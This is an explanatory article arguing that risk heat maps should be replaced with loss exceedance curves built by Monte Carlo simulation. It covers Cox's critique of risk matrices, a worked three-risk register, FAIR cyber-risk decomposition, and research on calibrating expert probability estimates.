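# Loss exceedance curves and Monte Carlo simulation as replacements for risk heat maps

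## What does a loss exceedance curve show that a heat map does not?

A loss exceedance curve plots, for each amount of money, the probability that an organisation's losses over a stated period, usually a year, will exceed it. Insurers use these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and nuclear engineers use similar ones for reactor accidents. Many other organisations record their risks on a heat map, or risk matrix, which is a coloured grid that places each risk by ordered categories of likelihood and impact. Critics say the grid discards information managers need and sometimes ranks risks in the wrong order. They propose replacing it with a loss exceedance curve, usually produced by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for uncertain inputs to obtain a distribution of outcomes.

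### How a risk gets its colour

On a five-by-five heat map, the rows might run from "rare" to "almost certain" and the columns from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The designer colours the 25 cells in advance. In a common scheme, each cell's score is its row number times its column number, both from 1 to 5, and cells that score 15 or more are red, those from 5 to 14 amber, and the rest green. Staff then agree on a row and a column for each risk and read off the colour. A risk in the fourth row and fourth column scores 16, so it is red.

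Heat maps are quick to make, and people can take part without knowing statistics. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends heat maps while listing their limits, values them for producing timely results in a workshop. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first and which can be set aside for now.

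A heat map's categories can be so wide that very different risks get the same score. Suppose the fourth likelihood category covers 2% to 20% a year and the fourth impact category covers $10m to $1bn. A risk with a 2% chance each year of costing $10m and a risk with a 20% chance of costing $1bn both fall in the same red cell, with a score of 16. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected annual loss of $200,000 for the first and $200m for the second, a thousand times as much. Even if each category spans only a factor of ten, expected losses within a single cell can differ a hundredfold. The top impact category usually has no upper limit.

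### Cox's critique

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard mathematical treatment of the problem. Its first result, on resolution, is that a typical heat map can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Cox used the term "range compression" for giving very different quantities the same rating, as happened with the two risks above.

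His second result is that a heat map can give the smaller risk the higher rating, which is worse for users than vagueness. On the five-by-five grid described earlier, a risk A with a 2.5% chance of costing $12m falls in the fourth category on both axes, so it scores 16 and is red. Risk B has a 1.9% chance of costing $900m. Its likelihood is just below the 2% boundary, so it scores 3 × 4 = 12 and is amber. Yet B's expected loss is $17.1m a year, 57 times A's $300,000, so a manager who funds red risks before amber ones will wrongly put A first.

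Such reversals can occur without contrived boundaries. Krisper (2021) repeats an example from Cox in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, using a grid from the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882C. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", but the one-ounce spill gets a medium rating because it looks negligible, while the ten-pound spill gets a high one. Yet the first fault spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

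Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains that the cause is geometric. If likelihood and impact are continuous scales, the points with the same expected loss form a curve that slopes downward, since a rarer event must do more damage to keep the product constant. Cell borders run only horizontally and vertically, so the curve cuts through cells, and near each cut some risks in the lower-rated cell exceed some in the higher-rated one. Cox required that every red risk exceed every green one, that no small change move a risk from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour, and that equal risks share a colour as far as the red and green cells allow. For a three-colour, three-by-three grid, only one colouring meets these requirements: green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right cell, and amber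 everywhere else. Few people would choose this colouring unprompted, and even with it an amber risk can be smaller than a green one.

Cox's most quoted finding is that a heat map can rank risks less accurately than chance. This happens when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that frequent risks are mild and severe ones are rare. On a two-by-two grid with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5, a risk that is low on both scales is rated low, and one that is high on only one scale is rated medium. If likelihood always equals 0.75 minus impact, a risk at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, with a product of likelihood and impact of about 0.14. A risk with an impact of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.65 is rated medium, with a product of 0.065. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller product than every low one, so the grid ranks all such pairs wrongly, while a coin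 toss would rank about half of them correctly.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on real risks, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. They found range compression, with risks coloured "low" running from 0.003 to 3 on their scale. The medium-rated infections were larger risks than the low-rated ones, however, and a reversal appeared only after they added data points generated from a curve fitted to the observed infections. They concluded that users should not abandon heat maps wholesale. The test was small, and the data contained no risks in the top two colours, most likely because blood services had already worked to reduce them. Negative correlation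 is likely in many other fields too, because people there also work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox himself wrote that heat maps can be very useful where likelihood and impact rise together.

Even with better colouring, a heat map would give each risk only one row and one column, although a data breach might cost $100,000 or $100m depending on what the intruders take. Its cells also cannot be added together. Vatanpour and colleagues note that ISO, the international standards body, lists this among the technique's limitations, since no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. A heat map therefore cannot show a finance director how likely the company is to lose more than $50m next year from all causes.

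### Reading the curve

A loss exceedance curve shows the probability that the total loss over the year, L, will be more than any given amount of money, x. The height of the curve at x is this exceedance probability, P(L > x). Statisticians more often work with F(x), the probability that the loss is x or less, and the height equals 1 − F(x).

Picture the curve for an invented company, with loss along the horizontal axis and probability up the vertical one. It starts at the left edge at 50%, because half of all years bring no loss. From there it can only fall or stay level, since any loss above $10m is also above $1m. It drops steeply at first and then flattens into a long, low stretch over the rare, very large losses, the tail. It reaches zero at the most the company could possibly lose. A few points along it look like this:

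| Loss in a year | Probability of exceeding it | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 2 years |
| $1m | 25% | 4 years |
| $10m | 10% | 10 years |
| $100m | 1% | 100 years |
| $500m | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

A reader can use the curve to find the probability of exceeding a given loss, or the loss that has a given probability of being exceeded. Reading up from $10m on the horizontal axis to the curve, then across to the vertical axis, gives a probability of 10%. Reading across from 1% on the vertical axis to the curve, then down, gives a loss of $100m. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives a 9% chance of a loss of more than $10m but no more than $100m.

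A loss's return period is one divided by the annual probability of exceeding it. A company has a 1% chance of exceeding its 100-year loss this year and, if nothing changes, the same chance next year, whatever happened before. People often misread the return period as a schedule, but the chance of at least one loss that large is almost 10% over ten independent years and about 63% over a hundred.

Roulette is a good test of the idea because the probabilities are known. Cyentia, a research firm that studies cyber-risk data, calculated the curve for a gambler who makes 250 even-money bets in an evening on an American wheel. The gambler loses more than 14 times the stake on half of all evenings, more than 34 times the stake on one evening in ten, and more than 50 times the stake on one in a hundred.

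The same curve gives three summary figures. Expected annual loss is the average loss across all simulated years. Value at risk is the loss at a chosen exceedance probability. The company's 99% value at risk is $100m because it has a 1% chance of losing more than that in a year. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the years that exceed the value at risk, here the worst 1%, so it depends on how far losses in those years exceed $100m.

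Rougier (2013), in *Quantifying hazard losses*, points out that expected loss equals the area under the curve. The two risks that shared a red cell show why. The first is a flat line at 2% that stops at $10m, a rectangle with an area of $200,000. The second is a flat line at 20% that runs all the way to $1bn, with an area of $200m. (The eye can judge such areas only when both axes have ordinary scales. Analysts often use logarithmic ones, which shrink the right-hand side of the picture.)

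Expected loss alone would be a poor replacement for a heat map's colours. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) compares a 10% chance of losing 1,000 with a 50% chance of losing 200. Both risks have an expected loss of 100, but their curves cross. The second curve is higher up to 200, and the first is higher from there to 1,000. A firm with reserves of 500 could survive a loss of 200 but not one of 1,000, and the curves show this difference while the expected losses do not.

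### From reactors to cyber security

In 1967 the British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactor designs against a line on a graph, with accident size (in curies of radioactive iodine-131 released) on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, report that the line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so an accident ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. Later British papers gave it a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as large had to be only ten times as rare. Farmer's line applied to each accident separately. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) distinguish such limits from limits on cumulative curves, which count every accident above a given size. A loss exceedance curve is cumulative in this sense. The best-known early examples are in the US Reactor Safety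 Study of 1975, which put deaths on the horizontal axis.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduced risk analysis to asking what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences are. The answer is a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage. To get a curve, the analyst sorts the list by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing $100m, a 3% chance of losing $10m and a 10% chance of losing $1m. Its probability of losing at least $100m is then 1%, at least $10m is 4%, and at least $1m is 14%. These points form a staircase, which the analyst can smooth. Adding the probabilities works only if no two scenarios can happen together. Real companies can suffer several losses in a year, which is one reason to simulate.

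Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula of probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as the whole curve, writing that "a single number is not a big enough concept". Rougier uses "risk" to mean the expected loss, which he uses to sort hazards before turning to the curve for any that need a closer look. The two positions are close in practice because both need the curve.

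They also proposed drawing a family of curves to show how confident the analyst is in the estimated frequencies. For example, the analyst might be 90% sure that the true frequency is no higher than one of the curves shows. They added an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and analysts would estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Most later research builds on this framework, though *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) objects that it is too vague to compute with until someone specifies how to measure likelihood and consequence.

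Insurers wanted the curve for a more commercial reason. Their catastrophe models combine simulated storms or earthquakes with data on the location, construction and insured value of buildings to produce a loss distribution, which is the possible losses and their probabilities. The average annual loss gives the fair price of a policy before expenses and profit. The tail of the distribution, which covers rare, very large losses, helps an insurer decide how much reinsurance to buy.

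The consultant Douglas Hubbard and the security executive Richard Seiersen made the most prominent proposal to use loss exceedance curves in cyber security, in their 2016 book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. Austin (2016), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*, identified its central question as whether anyone can do better than rating scales such as high, medium and low. Hubbard and Seiersen answer that measuring a risk means attaching probabilities and losses to a set of possibilities. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* quotes their example of a 10% chance that a data breach leads to a legal liability of more than $10m, which is one point on a loss exceedance curve. They would have security teams estimate ranges instead of categories, simulate the year's losses, and compare the resulting curve with a second curve showing how much risk the organisation will accept.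 Cyentia expects such curves to become standard in the field, but warns that security incidents are rare and often poorly documented, so the curve becomes less accurate as the return period grows.

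## How is the curve built from a list of risks?

Most organisations with a heat map already keep a risk register, which lists each risk with a likelihood score and an impact score. Hubbard and Seiersen's simplest method keeps the list and replaces the scores. In the second edition of their book, they call the method a one-for-one substitution for the components of a heat map (chapter "Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk") and say it needs only an Excel spreadsheet (chapter "The Rapid Risk Audit").

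### Replacing the scores

Estimators replace each risk's likelihood score with the probability that the event will happen in the next year. They replace its impact score with a 90% interval, a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the loss if the event happens. They have to make both estimates afresh, because if a likelihood score of 4 covered everything from 2% to 20% a year, no conversion table can recover the figure that staff had in mind.

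Take an invented company with three risks:

| Risk | Old scores (likelihood × impact) | Annual probability | 90% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 4 × 2 = 8 | 30% | $0.2m to $5m |
| B: data theft | 3 × 3 = 9 | 10% | $1m to $20m |
| C: severe incident | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2% | $10m to $500m |

The three risks have almost equal old scores, and all would be amber under the colour scheme described earlier, but their new estimates differ widely. Everything below takes these estimates as given, leaving aside whether people can supply them reliably.

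Each entry has to describe an event that someone could count. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, a standard from an industry consortium, advises analysts to split entries that mix different kinds of loss. For example, if a thief takes a laptop from an employee's car, the cost of the hardware and the cost of the lost data may be easier to analyse separately.

### Fitting a distribution to the interval

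A 90% interval fixes only two points, but the simulation needs a probability for every possible loss, so analysts usually fit a lognormal distribution to the interval. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so losses are never negative and are occasionally far above the typical one. Other distributions can match the same interval but assign very different probabilities to extreme losses.

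Two numbers define a lognormal: μ, the mean of the logged losses, and σ, their standard deviation. If L and U are the lower and upper bounds of the interval, then

μ = (ln L + ln U) / 2

σ = (ln U − ln L) / 3.29

The 3.29 comes from the bell curve, which has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The lower and upper bounds are therefore 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart.

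For risk C, with losses in millions of dollars, ln 10 is 2.303 and ln 500 is 6.215, so μ is 4.259 and σ is 1.189. The median loss is e^μ, or $71m. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or $143m, twice the median, because a few enormous losses raise it. Risk A has a median of $1m and a mean of $1.6m, and risk B a median of $4.5m and a mean of $6.8m.

The upper bound is the 95th percentile, so 5% of severe incidents cost more than $500m, and with this σ about 1.3% cost more than $1bn. An estimator who meant $500m as the worst conceivable loss has misunderstood the bound. This mistake is easy to make because The Open Group calls the two bounds the minimum and maximum, while asking that 5% of outcomes fall outside each.

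A third estimate can reveal a poor fit. *Risk Quantification Prototype*, a worked program for a 2024 conference talk, asks experts for a "most likely" loss as well as the two bounds, and compares it with the median of the fitted lognormal. For technology outages, the *Risk Quantification Prototype* experts' average answer was $13,000, which is 16% above the fitted median. A much larger gap would suggest that the lognormal does not match what the experts believe. (Anyone copying the method should follow the code, since the formula printed for μ leaves out the logarithm of the lower bound.)

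### Drawing the years

Each row of the spreadsheet is one possible version of next year. For each risk, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the number is below the risk's annual probability. Suppose the draws are 0.21 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.55 for C. Only A happens, because only its draw is below its probability, which is 0.30. A second random number then sets the size of the loss. If it is 0.80, the loss is the 80th percentile of A's lognormal distribution, $2.3m. The other risks cost nothing, so the year's total is $2.3m.

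The spreadsheet repeats this for, say, 10,000 rows, each representing one simulated year. The total is zero in about 6,170 of them, because the chance that none of the three events occurs is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 61.7%. The analyst sorts the totals from largest to smallest and divides each one's rank by the number of years to get its exceedance probability. Insurers' models use the same rule. In Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve*, the largest loss in 10,000 simulated years has an exceedance probability of 0.01%, and the second largest 0.02%. Plotting the losses against these probabilities gives the loss exceedance curve.

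Counting the simulated results gives the same curve as ranking them. The FAIR Institute, which promotes a method described below, has a training tool that divides the range of losses into segments and finds the percentage of results at or above each one. Averaging all the simulated totals, including the zeros, gives the expected annual loss.

A manager can read the finished curve without knowing how it was built. For example, a curve in Hubbard's *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It* (2024) shows a roughly 40% chance per year of losing more than $10m and a roughly 10% chance of losing more than $200m.

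### The curve for single events

An analyst can calculate the chance that at least one single event exceeds a given amount without running a simulation. For each risk, the analyst multiplies the annual probability by the share of its losses above that amount. Half of all outages cost more than $1m, so A has a 15% chance of producing such a loss. The figure for B is 10% × 95% = 9.5%, and for C it is almost exactly 2%. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them produces a loss above $1m is 0.85 × 0.905 × 0.98, or 75.4%, so the chance of at least one is 24.6%. Adding the three figures would give 26.5%, which is too high because it counts years with more than one such loss more than once.

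The same steps give the rest of the curve:

| Size of a single loss | A | B | C | At least one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1m | 15% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 24.6% |
| Over $10m | 0.28% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Over $100m | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.77% | 0.77% |
| Over $1bn | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.026% | 0.026% |

Outages account for most losses above $1m but very few above $10m, where data thefts and severe incidents contribute about equally. Almost all losses above $100m come from C.

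The expected annual loss is the sum of each risk's annual probability times its mean loss. A contributes $0.48m, B $0.68m and C $2.87m, for a total of about $4.0m. C therefore accounts for 71% of the expected loss, even though it has only a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Its contribution depends heavily on the upper bound of its loss interval. If the estimator had set that bound at $1bn instead of $500m, C would have contributed about $5.3m.

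### Breaking a risk into its causes

An expert may not know whether the chance of a data theft is 10% or 3%, but may know something about how often attackers try. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) splits a cyber risk into the frequency and size of losses, then splits each of those again. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines the terms.

The number of losses a year depends on the number of attempts and the probability that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come into contact with the target and how likely they are to act when they do. Suppose thieves come across the company's customer database 50 times a year and attack it one time in ten. They make five attempts a year, and if 2% succeed, the company can expect 0.1 thefts a year, close to the 10% in the register.

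FAIR calls the probability that an attempt succeeds "vulnerability". An analyst with records of attempts and losses can divide the number of losses by the number of attempts. Without records, the analyst estimates the attackers' capability and the strength of the defences, both as percentiles of the population of attackers. Defences at the 80th percentile would stop 80% of attackers, so one picked at random would have a 20% chance of getting through. If only the top 40% of attackers target the database, half of them are above the 80th percentile and the vulnerability is 50%. In practice both inputs are ranges, so the simulation repeatedly draws a value from each and counts how often capability exceeds strength.

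The size of a loss has two parts. The primary loss is the direct cost to the company, such as investigating a theft and replacing equipment. The secondary loss comes from the reactions of others, such as customers who sue or regulators who impose fines, and has its own probability because such reactions do not follow every incident. FAIR lists six forms of loss that can appear in either part:

- lost productivity
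- response costs
- replacement costs
- fines and judgments
- lost competitive advantage
- damage to reputation

Splitting a risk into parts does not always improve the estimate. The Open Group advises analysts to start at the top and go down a level only when they have better data there or the decision requires it. Someone choosing between two defences, for instance, needs to see how each would change the probability that an attack succeeds. Going down a level can also replace a hard question with a harder one, such as how strong a security control is. The Open Group acknowledges that controls have no scale comparable to the measurable strength rating of a rope.

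Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, say that analysts often struggle to estimate contact frequency and vulnerability, and that FAIR does not fully specify how to get these numbers from an organisation's own data. They tried predicting incidents directly from security monitoring of 110,924 machines in 23 organisations. Given one machine that had an incident the following week and one that did not, their model gave the first a higher score about 90% of the time. The method addresses only how often incidents happen, and only in organisations with this kind of monitoring.

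### Counting events

The yes-or-no draw allows each risk to happen at most once a year. This is reasonable for a severe incident but not for an outage, which could easily happen twice. FAIR therefore normally measures frequency in events per year, and uses a probability for an event that can happen only once.

To simulate a count, the computer usually draws from a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events when they occur independently at a constant average rate. An average of 0.357 outages a year matches the register's 30% chance of at least one, but it also allows a 5% chance of two or more, which raises A's expected annual loss from $0.48m to $0.58m. For C, the chance of two or more events is only 0.02%, so the change makes almost no difference. The register keeps the simpler yes-or-no version for all three risks.

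If several events can happen in one year, the simulation has to draw a separate loss for each. The program in *Risk Quantification Prototype* draws the number of events in a year, draws a lognormal loss for each event, and adds up the losses.

People often draw one loss and multiply it by the number of events, which Vose Software's *Common spreadsheet mistakes in risk modeling* lists as an error. Its example is the revenue from 5,000 customers who spend an average of $20 each, with a standard deviation of $15. Multiplying one draw by 5,000 assumes every customer spends the same amount, so the total has a standard deviation of $75,000. Adding 5,000 separate draws gives a standard deviation of about $1,060, because high and low spenders largely cancel out.

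Losses must be measured in a unit that can be added together, such as money, rather than in heat-map scores. *Notes on Risk Assessment, I* recommends choosing such a unit, which it calls an "extensive quantity".

### Single events and yearly totals

Insurers use two kinds of exceedance curve. An occurrence curve uses the largest single loss in each simulated year, while an aggregate curve uses the sum of the year's losses. The table of single events above gives points on an occurrence curve. A finance director who wants to know how much the company could lose next year needs the aggregate curve, and an insurer whose reinsurance pays out per event needs the occurrence curve.

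The aggregate curve can never be below the occurrence curve, since a year's total is at least as large as its largest loss. The two differ only because of years with more than one event, which make up about 3.7% of years for this register. The gap is small with these inputs, as the chance of exceeding $10m is about 4.2% for the yearly total and 4.0% for a single event. The gap would be much larger for a company with dozens of frequent, moderate risks. The sum of several lognormal losses has no exact formula, so the aggregate curve needs simulation.

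### Why percentiles do not add

Suppose three departments each simulate one of the risks A, B and C, and report the loss that their risk has a 1% chance of exceeding. The figures are $6m for A, $14m for B and $71m for C, which total $91m. But the company's total loss has about a 1% chance of exceeding $73m, because the three departments are unlikely to have their bad years at the same time.

Adding percentiles can also give too low a figure. At 5%, the three losses are $2.6m, $4.5m and zero (C happens in only 2% of years), which add up to about $7m. The company's actual 5% loss is a little over $8m. C adds nothing to the sum, but it still makes a large loss more likely for the company.

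Verisk, which sells catastrophe models to insurers, finds the same pattern in a property portfolio split between two regions. At 1%, the regions' separate losses add up to $981m, but the correct combined figure is $902m. At 5%, the sum is $124.5m, slightly below the correct figure of $126.0m.

Adding the losses within each simulated year and then ranking the totals gives the correct combined curve. Verisk demonstrates this with ten simulated years of hurricanes and earthquakes. The second-largest losses, which are the 20% losses, are $888m for hurricanes and $215m for earthquakes. They add up to $1,103m, but they happened in different years, and the second-largest combined total is only $888m. At 30%, adding the separate losses gives $544m, which is too low because the third-largest combined total is $764m. Departments that want to combine their results therefore have to share their losses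 for each simulated year, not just their percentiles.

Expected annual losses do add, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The two regions' expected losses are $37.7m and $9.8m. Their unrounded values sum to $47.4m, the same figure the combined simulation gives.

### Risks that share a cause

Everything so far assumes that one risk happening doesn't make the others more likely. Both of The Open Group's standards make a similar assumption about the inputs to a FAIR analysis. This assumption is often wrong, since one flaw in widely used software can expose every office of a company on the same day. Splitting a scenario into several can also make it wrong. The stolen laptop's hardware and data have separate entries, but the company loses both in the same theft.

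A company has ten offices, each with a 10% chance a year of losing $1m. The expected annual loss is $1m whether or not the offices are independent. If they are, the company has about a 0.015% chance of losing more than $5m, because at least six offices would have to be hit in the same year. If one shared cause hits either all of them or none, that chance is 10%. The chance of a year with no loss also rises, from 35% to 90%, so a few quiet years could easily mislead the company about its risk.

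The three-risk register is less sensitive because C alone produces most of the tail. Suppose severe incidents occur only in years with a data theft, and data thefts only in years with an outage. All three then happen in 2% of years instead of 0.06%, but the chance of losing more than $100m in total rises only from about 0.78% to 0.83%. The chance of at least one event above $1m falls from 24.6% to 19.8% because the same events now occur in fewer years.

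An analyst can model a shared cause by simulating it before the risks that depend on it. In each simulated year, the program randomly determines whether the software flaw appears and, if it does, uses higher probabilities for those risks. A more general tool is a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Peters and Eian discuss copulas for combining their predictions for individual machines, since the distribution of the total depends on how incidents cluster and on each machine's own probability. They left modelling how dependence changes to future work. Evidence for such a model is usually scarce, because estimating how often two rare events coincide takes even more data than estimating how often either one occurs.

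### How many years to simulate

A simulated curve also contains sampling error, because it depends on which random numbers were drawn. This error is worst in the tail. If the true chance of exceeding some loss in a year is 1 in 1,000, a run of 10,000 simulated years will contain ten years that exceed it on average. The count will usually fall between 5 and 16, which gives an estimated probability between 0.05% and 0.16%. A run of 1,000 years will contain one on average, and 37% of such runs will contain none.

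Some commercial tools use runs this short. Zscaler's *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a product that runs 1,000 trials per curve, including one curve for an organisation's current risk and another for its risk after fixing its ten largest problems. That is enough to estimate the loss with a 10% chance of being exceeded reasonably well, but a difference between two such curves at 0.1% could easily be due to chance.

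In the Verisk hurricane example, the 40th-largest loss in 10,000 years, which has an exceedance probability of 0.4%, is $153.6m. The 36th is $161.9m and the 44th is $141.2m. A different set of random numbers could easily have shifted the ranking by four places.

The average is also imprecise when rare losses dominate it. For the three-risk register, the expected annual loss of $4.0m has a standard error of about $1.3m after 1,000 simulated years and $0.4m after 10,000. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many years. Risks with very wide intervals need even longer runs. The breach in *Risk Quantification Prototype* has a 90% interval from $1,850 to $44m, and 50,000 simulated years gave an average annual loss of $7.0m, compared with an exact figure of about $8.1m for those inputs. Much of the exact figure comes from losses so rare that a run of that length may contain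 few or none.

An ordinary laptop can simulate a million years of a three-risk register in seconds, but extra trials reduce only the sampling error. If the true chance of a severe incident is 4% and the register lists it as 2%, the curve will be wrong however many trials are run.

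## Can people give probabilities that are worth simulating?

The probabilities and loss ranges in the three-risk register were assumed. They are worth simulating only if the people who supplied them are calibrated. Events that a calibrated estimator calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and the estimator's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Most people who have never practised give poorly calibrated intervals, and these intervals determine the size of the losses on the curve.

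### Scoring an estimator

In the simplest test, estimators give 90% intervals for ten questions with numerical answers. The sample test in Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* includes questions about the speed record a British steam locomotive set in 1938 and the length of a business card in inches. Estimators don't need to know the answers, since they can give a wider interval when they know less. A calibrated estimator's intervals contain nine of the ten answers on average.

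A ten-question test can reveal serious overconfidence, but it can't confirm that someone is well calibrated. If a person's 90% ranges are calibrated, there is only a 1.3% chance that six or fewer of the ten will contain the true answer, so a score of six is strong evidence of overconfidence. But someone whose ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time will still score nine or ten in 38% of tests. A person can also cheat to score nine by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

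The Brier score is the usual measure for events that either happen or don't. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper", because estimators do best by stating what they believe. For an event with a true chance of 10%, someone who says 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and someone who says 30% has an expected score of 0.13.

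A good score takes more than calibration. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, give a formula that splits the average Brier score into three terms:

B = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

Here N is the number of forecasts and c is the share of forecast events that happened. The sums run over groups of forecasts with the same stated probability rₜ, where nₜ is the size of the group and cₜ is the share of its events that happened. The first term measures how uncertain the events were, the second measures miscalibration, and the third, resolution, improves the score when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

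Suppose a security team gives a 40% probability to each of 50 events, of which 15 happen, and 10% to each of another 50, of which 5 happen. Overall, 20% of the events happen, so the uncertainty term of the team's Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Miscalibration adds 0.005, because only 30% of the events given a 40% probability happened. Resolution subtracts 0.01, because the team distinguished more likely events from less likely ones. The total is 0.155. Another team that gave every event 20% would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.16, which is slightly worse because lower scores are better.

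### How narrow people's ranges are

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people's ranges were almost always too narrow. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Moore and Healy later reported in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Soll and Klayman (2004) found in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that some intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Their participants were much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers.

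An error of this size matters most in the tail. Suppose the register's 90% range for a severe incident, $10m to $500m, has only a 50% chance of containing the loss. If the loss is still lognormal with the same median, σ rises from 1.19 to 2.90, and the correct 90% interval runs from $0.6m to $8.3bn. The annual chance of a severe incident costing more than $100m rises only from 0.77% to 0.91%, but the chance of one costing more than $1bn rises about 14-fold, from 0.026% to 0.36%.

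Expertise doesn't eliminate overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and university students to estimate ranges for quantities relating to the IT industry and the students' university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

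Some groups do much better. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) also lists racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players. All of them find out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster can check hundreds of forecasts a year, while a security manager may go a whole career without seeing a $500m incident. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that were underconfident rather than overconfident.

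### Hubbard's training

Hubbard's company sells an online course in calibration that takes three to four hours. Trainees answer batches of general-knowledge questions and see their results after each batch. For some questions they give a 90% interval, and for others they say whether a statement is true and how confident they are.

The main technique is the equivalent bet. Trainees imagine choosing between two games with the same $1,000 prize. In one, they win if the true value falls inside their 90% interval. In the other, they spin a wheel that has a 90% chance of winning. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel doesn't believe the interval has a 90% chance of being right and should widen it, while anyone who would rather bet on the interval should narrow it. The trainee adjusts the interval until the two games seem equally attractive.

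The course applies the bet to each bound separately, using a wheel that wins 95% of the time. For the severe incident, an estimator would choose between spinning the wheel and betting that the loss will be below $500m. Because most people widen their ranges too little, the course tells them to start with an extremely wide range and cut it down. They then do a "premortem", in which they assume their answer is wrong and look for reasons why.

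The Uncertainty Project reports Hubbard's finding that people's 90% confidence intervals contain the right answer to only about 11 of 20 test questions. The forum post *How to calibrate your confidence intervals* relays his claim, based on tests of hundreds of people, that half a day of training makes 90% of people almost perfect estimators. Hubbard sells the training, so independent tests matter more.

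Kelly and Mandel bought a calibration course at the normal price for 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, and tested them before and after it on the populations of large cities. The analysts' intervals improved by more than a standard deviation. On true-or-false statements, however, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Improvement on one task did not correlate significantly with improvement on the other.

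Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts generally less confident but no better at judging how much they knew. An overconfident analyst will benefit, but one who was already well calibrated may get worse. The study had no untrained comparison group, and half the analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

A risk register needs both kinds of estimate, since each entry has an annual probability and a loss interval. Training that only lowers confidence should improve the intervals. But it might lead an analyst to raise a well-judged 2% probability of a severe incident to 4%, which would double that risk's contribution to the expected annual loss.

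Better calibration also doesn't bring better resolution, which is the ability to tell likely answers from unlikely ones. Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence but didn't improve their resolution. Feedback about the subject matter improved their resolution but made them more overconfident. A security team probably needs both kinds of feedback.

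Changing how the question is asked can also reduce overconfidence. *How To Survey Confidence* cites an experiment in which experts gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, still too low but much better than earlier studies had found. In his dissertation, Haran divided the range of possible values into segments and asked for a probability for each, which reduced overconfidence and sometimes removed it.

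Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction, such as stretching everyone's ranges by a fixed factor, will work consistently. In his reading of the research, the problem is psychological, and some changes to how people think about the question might help a lot.

### Combining several experts

An organisation with several experts can average their answers, but the choice of average matters for rare events. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%. The geometric average, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, is 0.1%.

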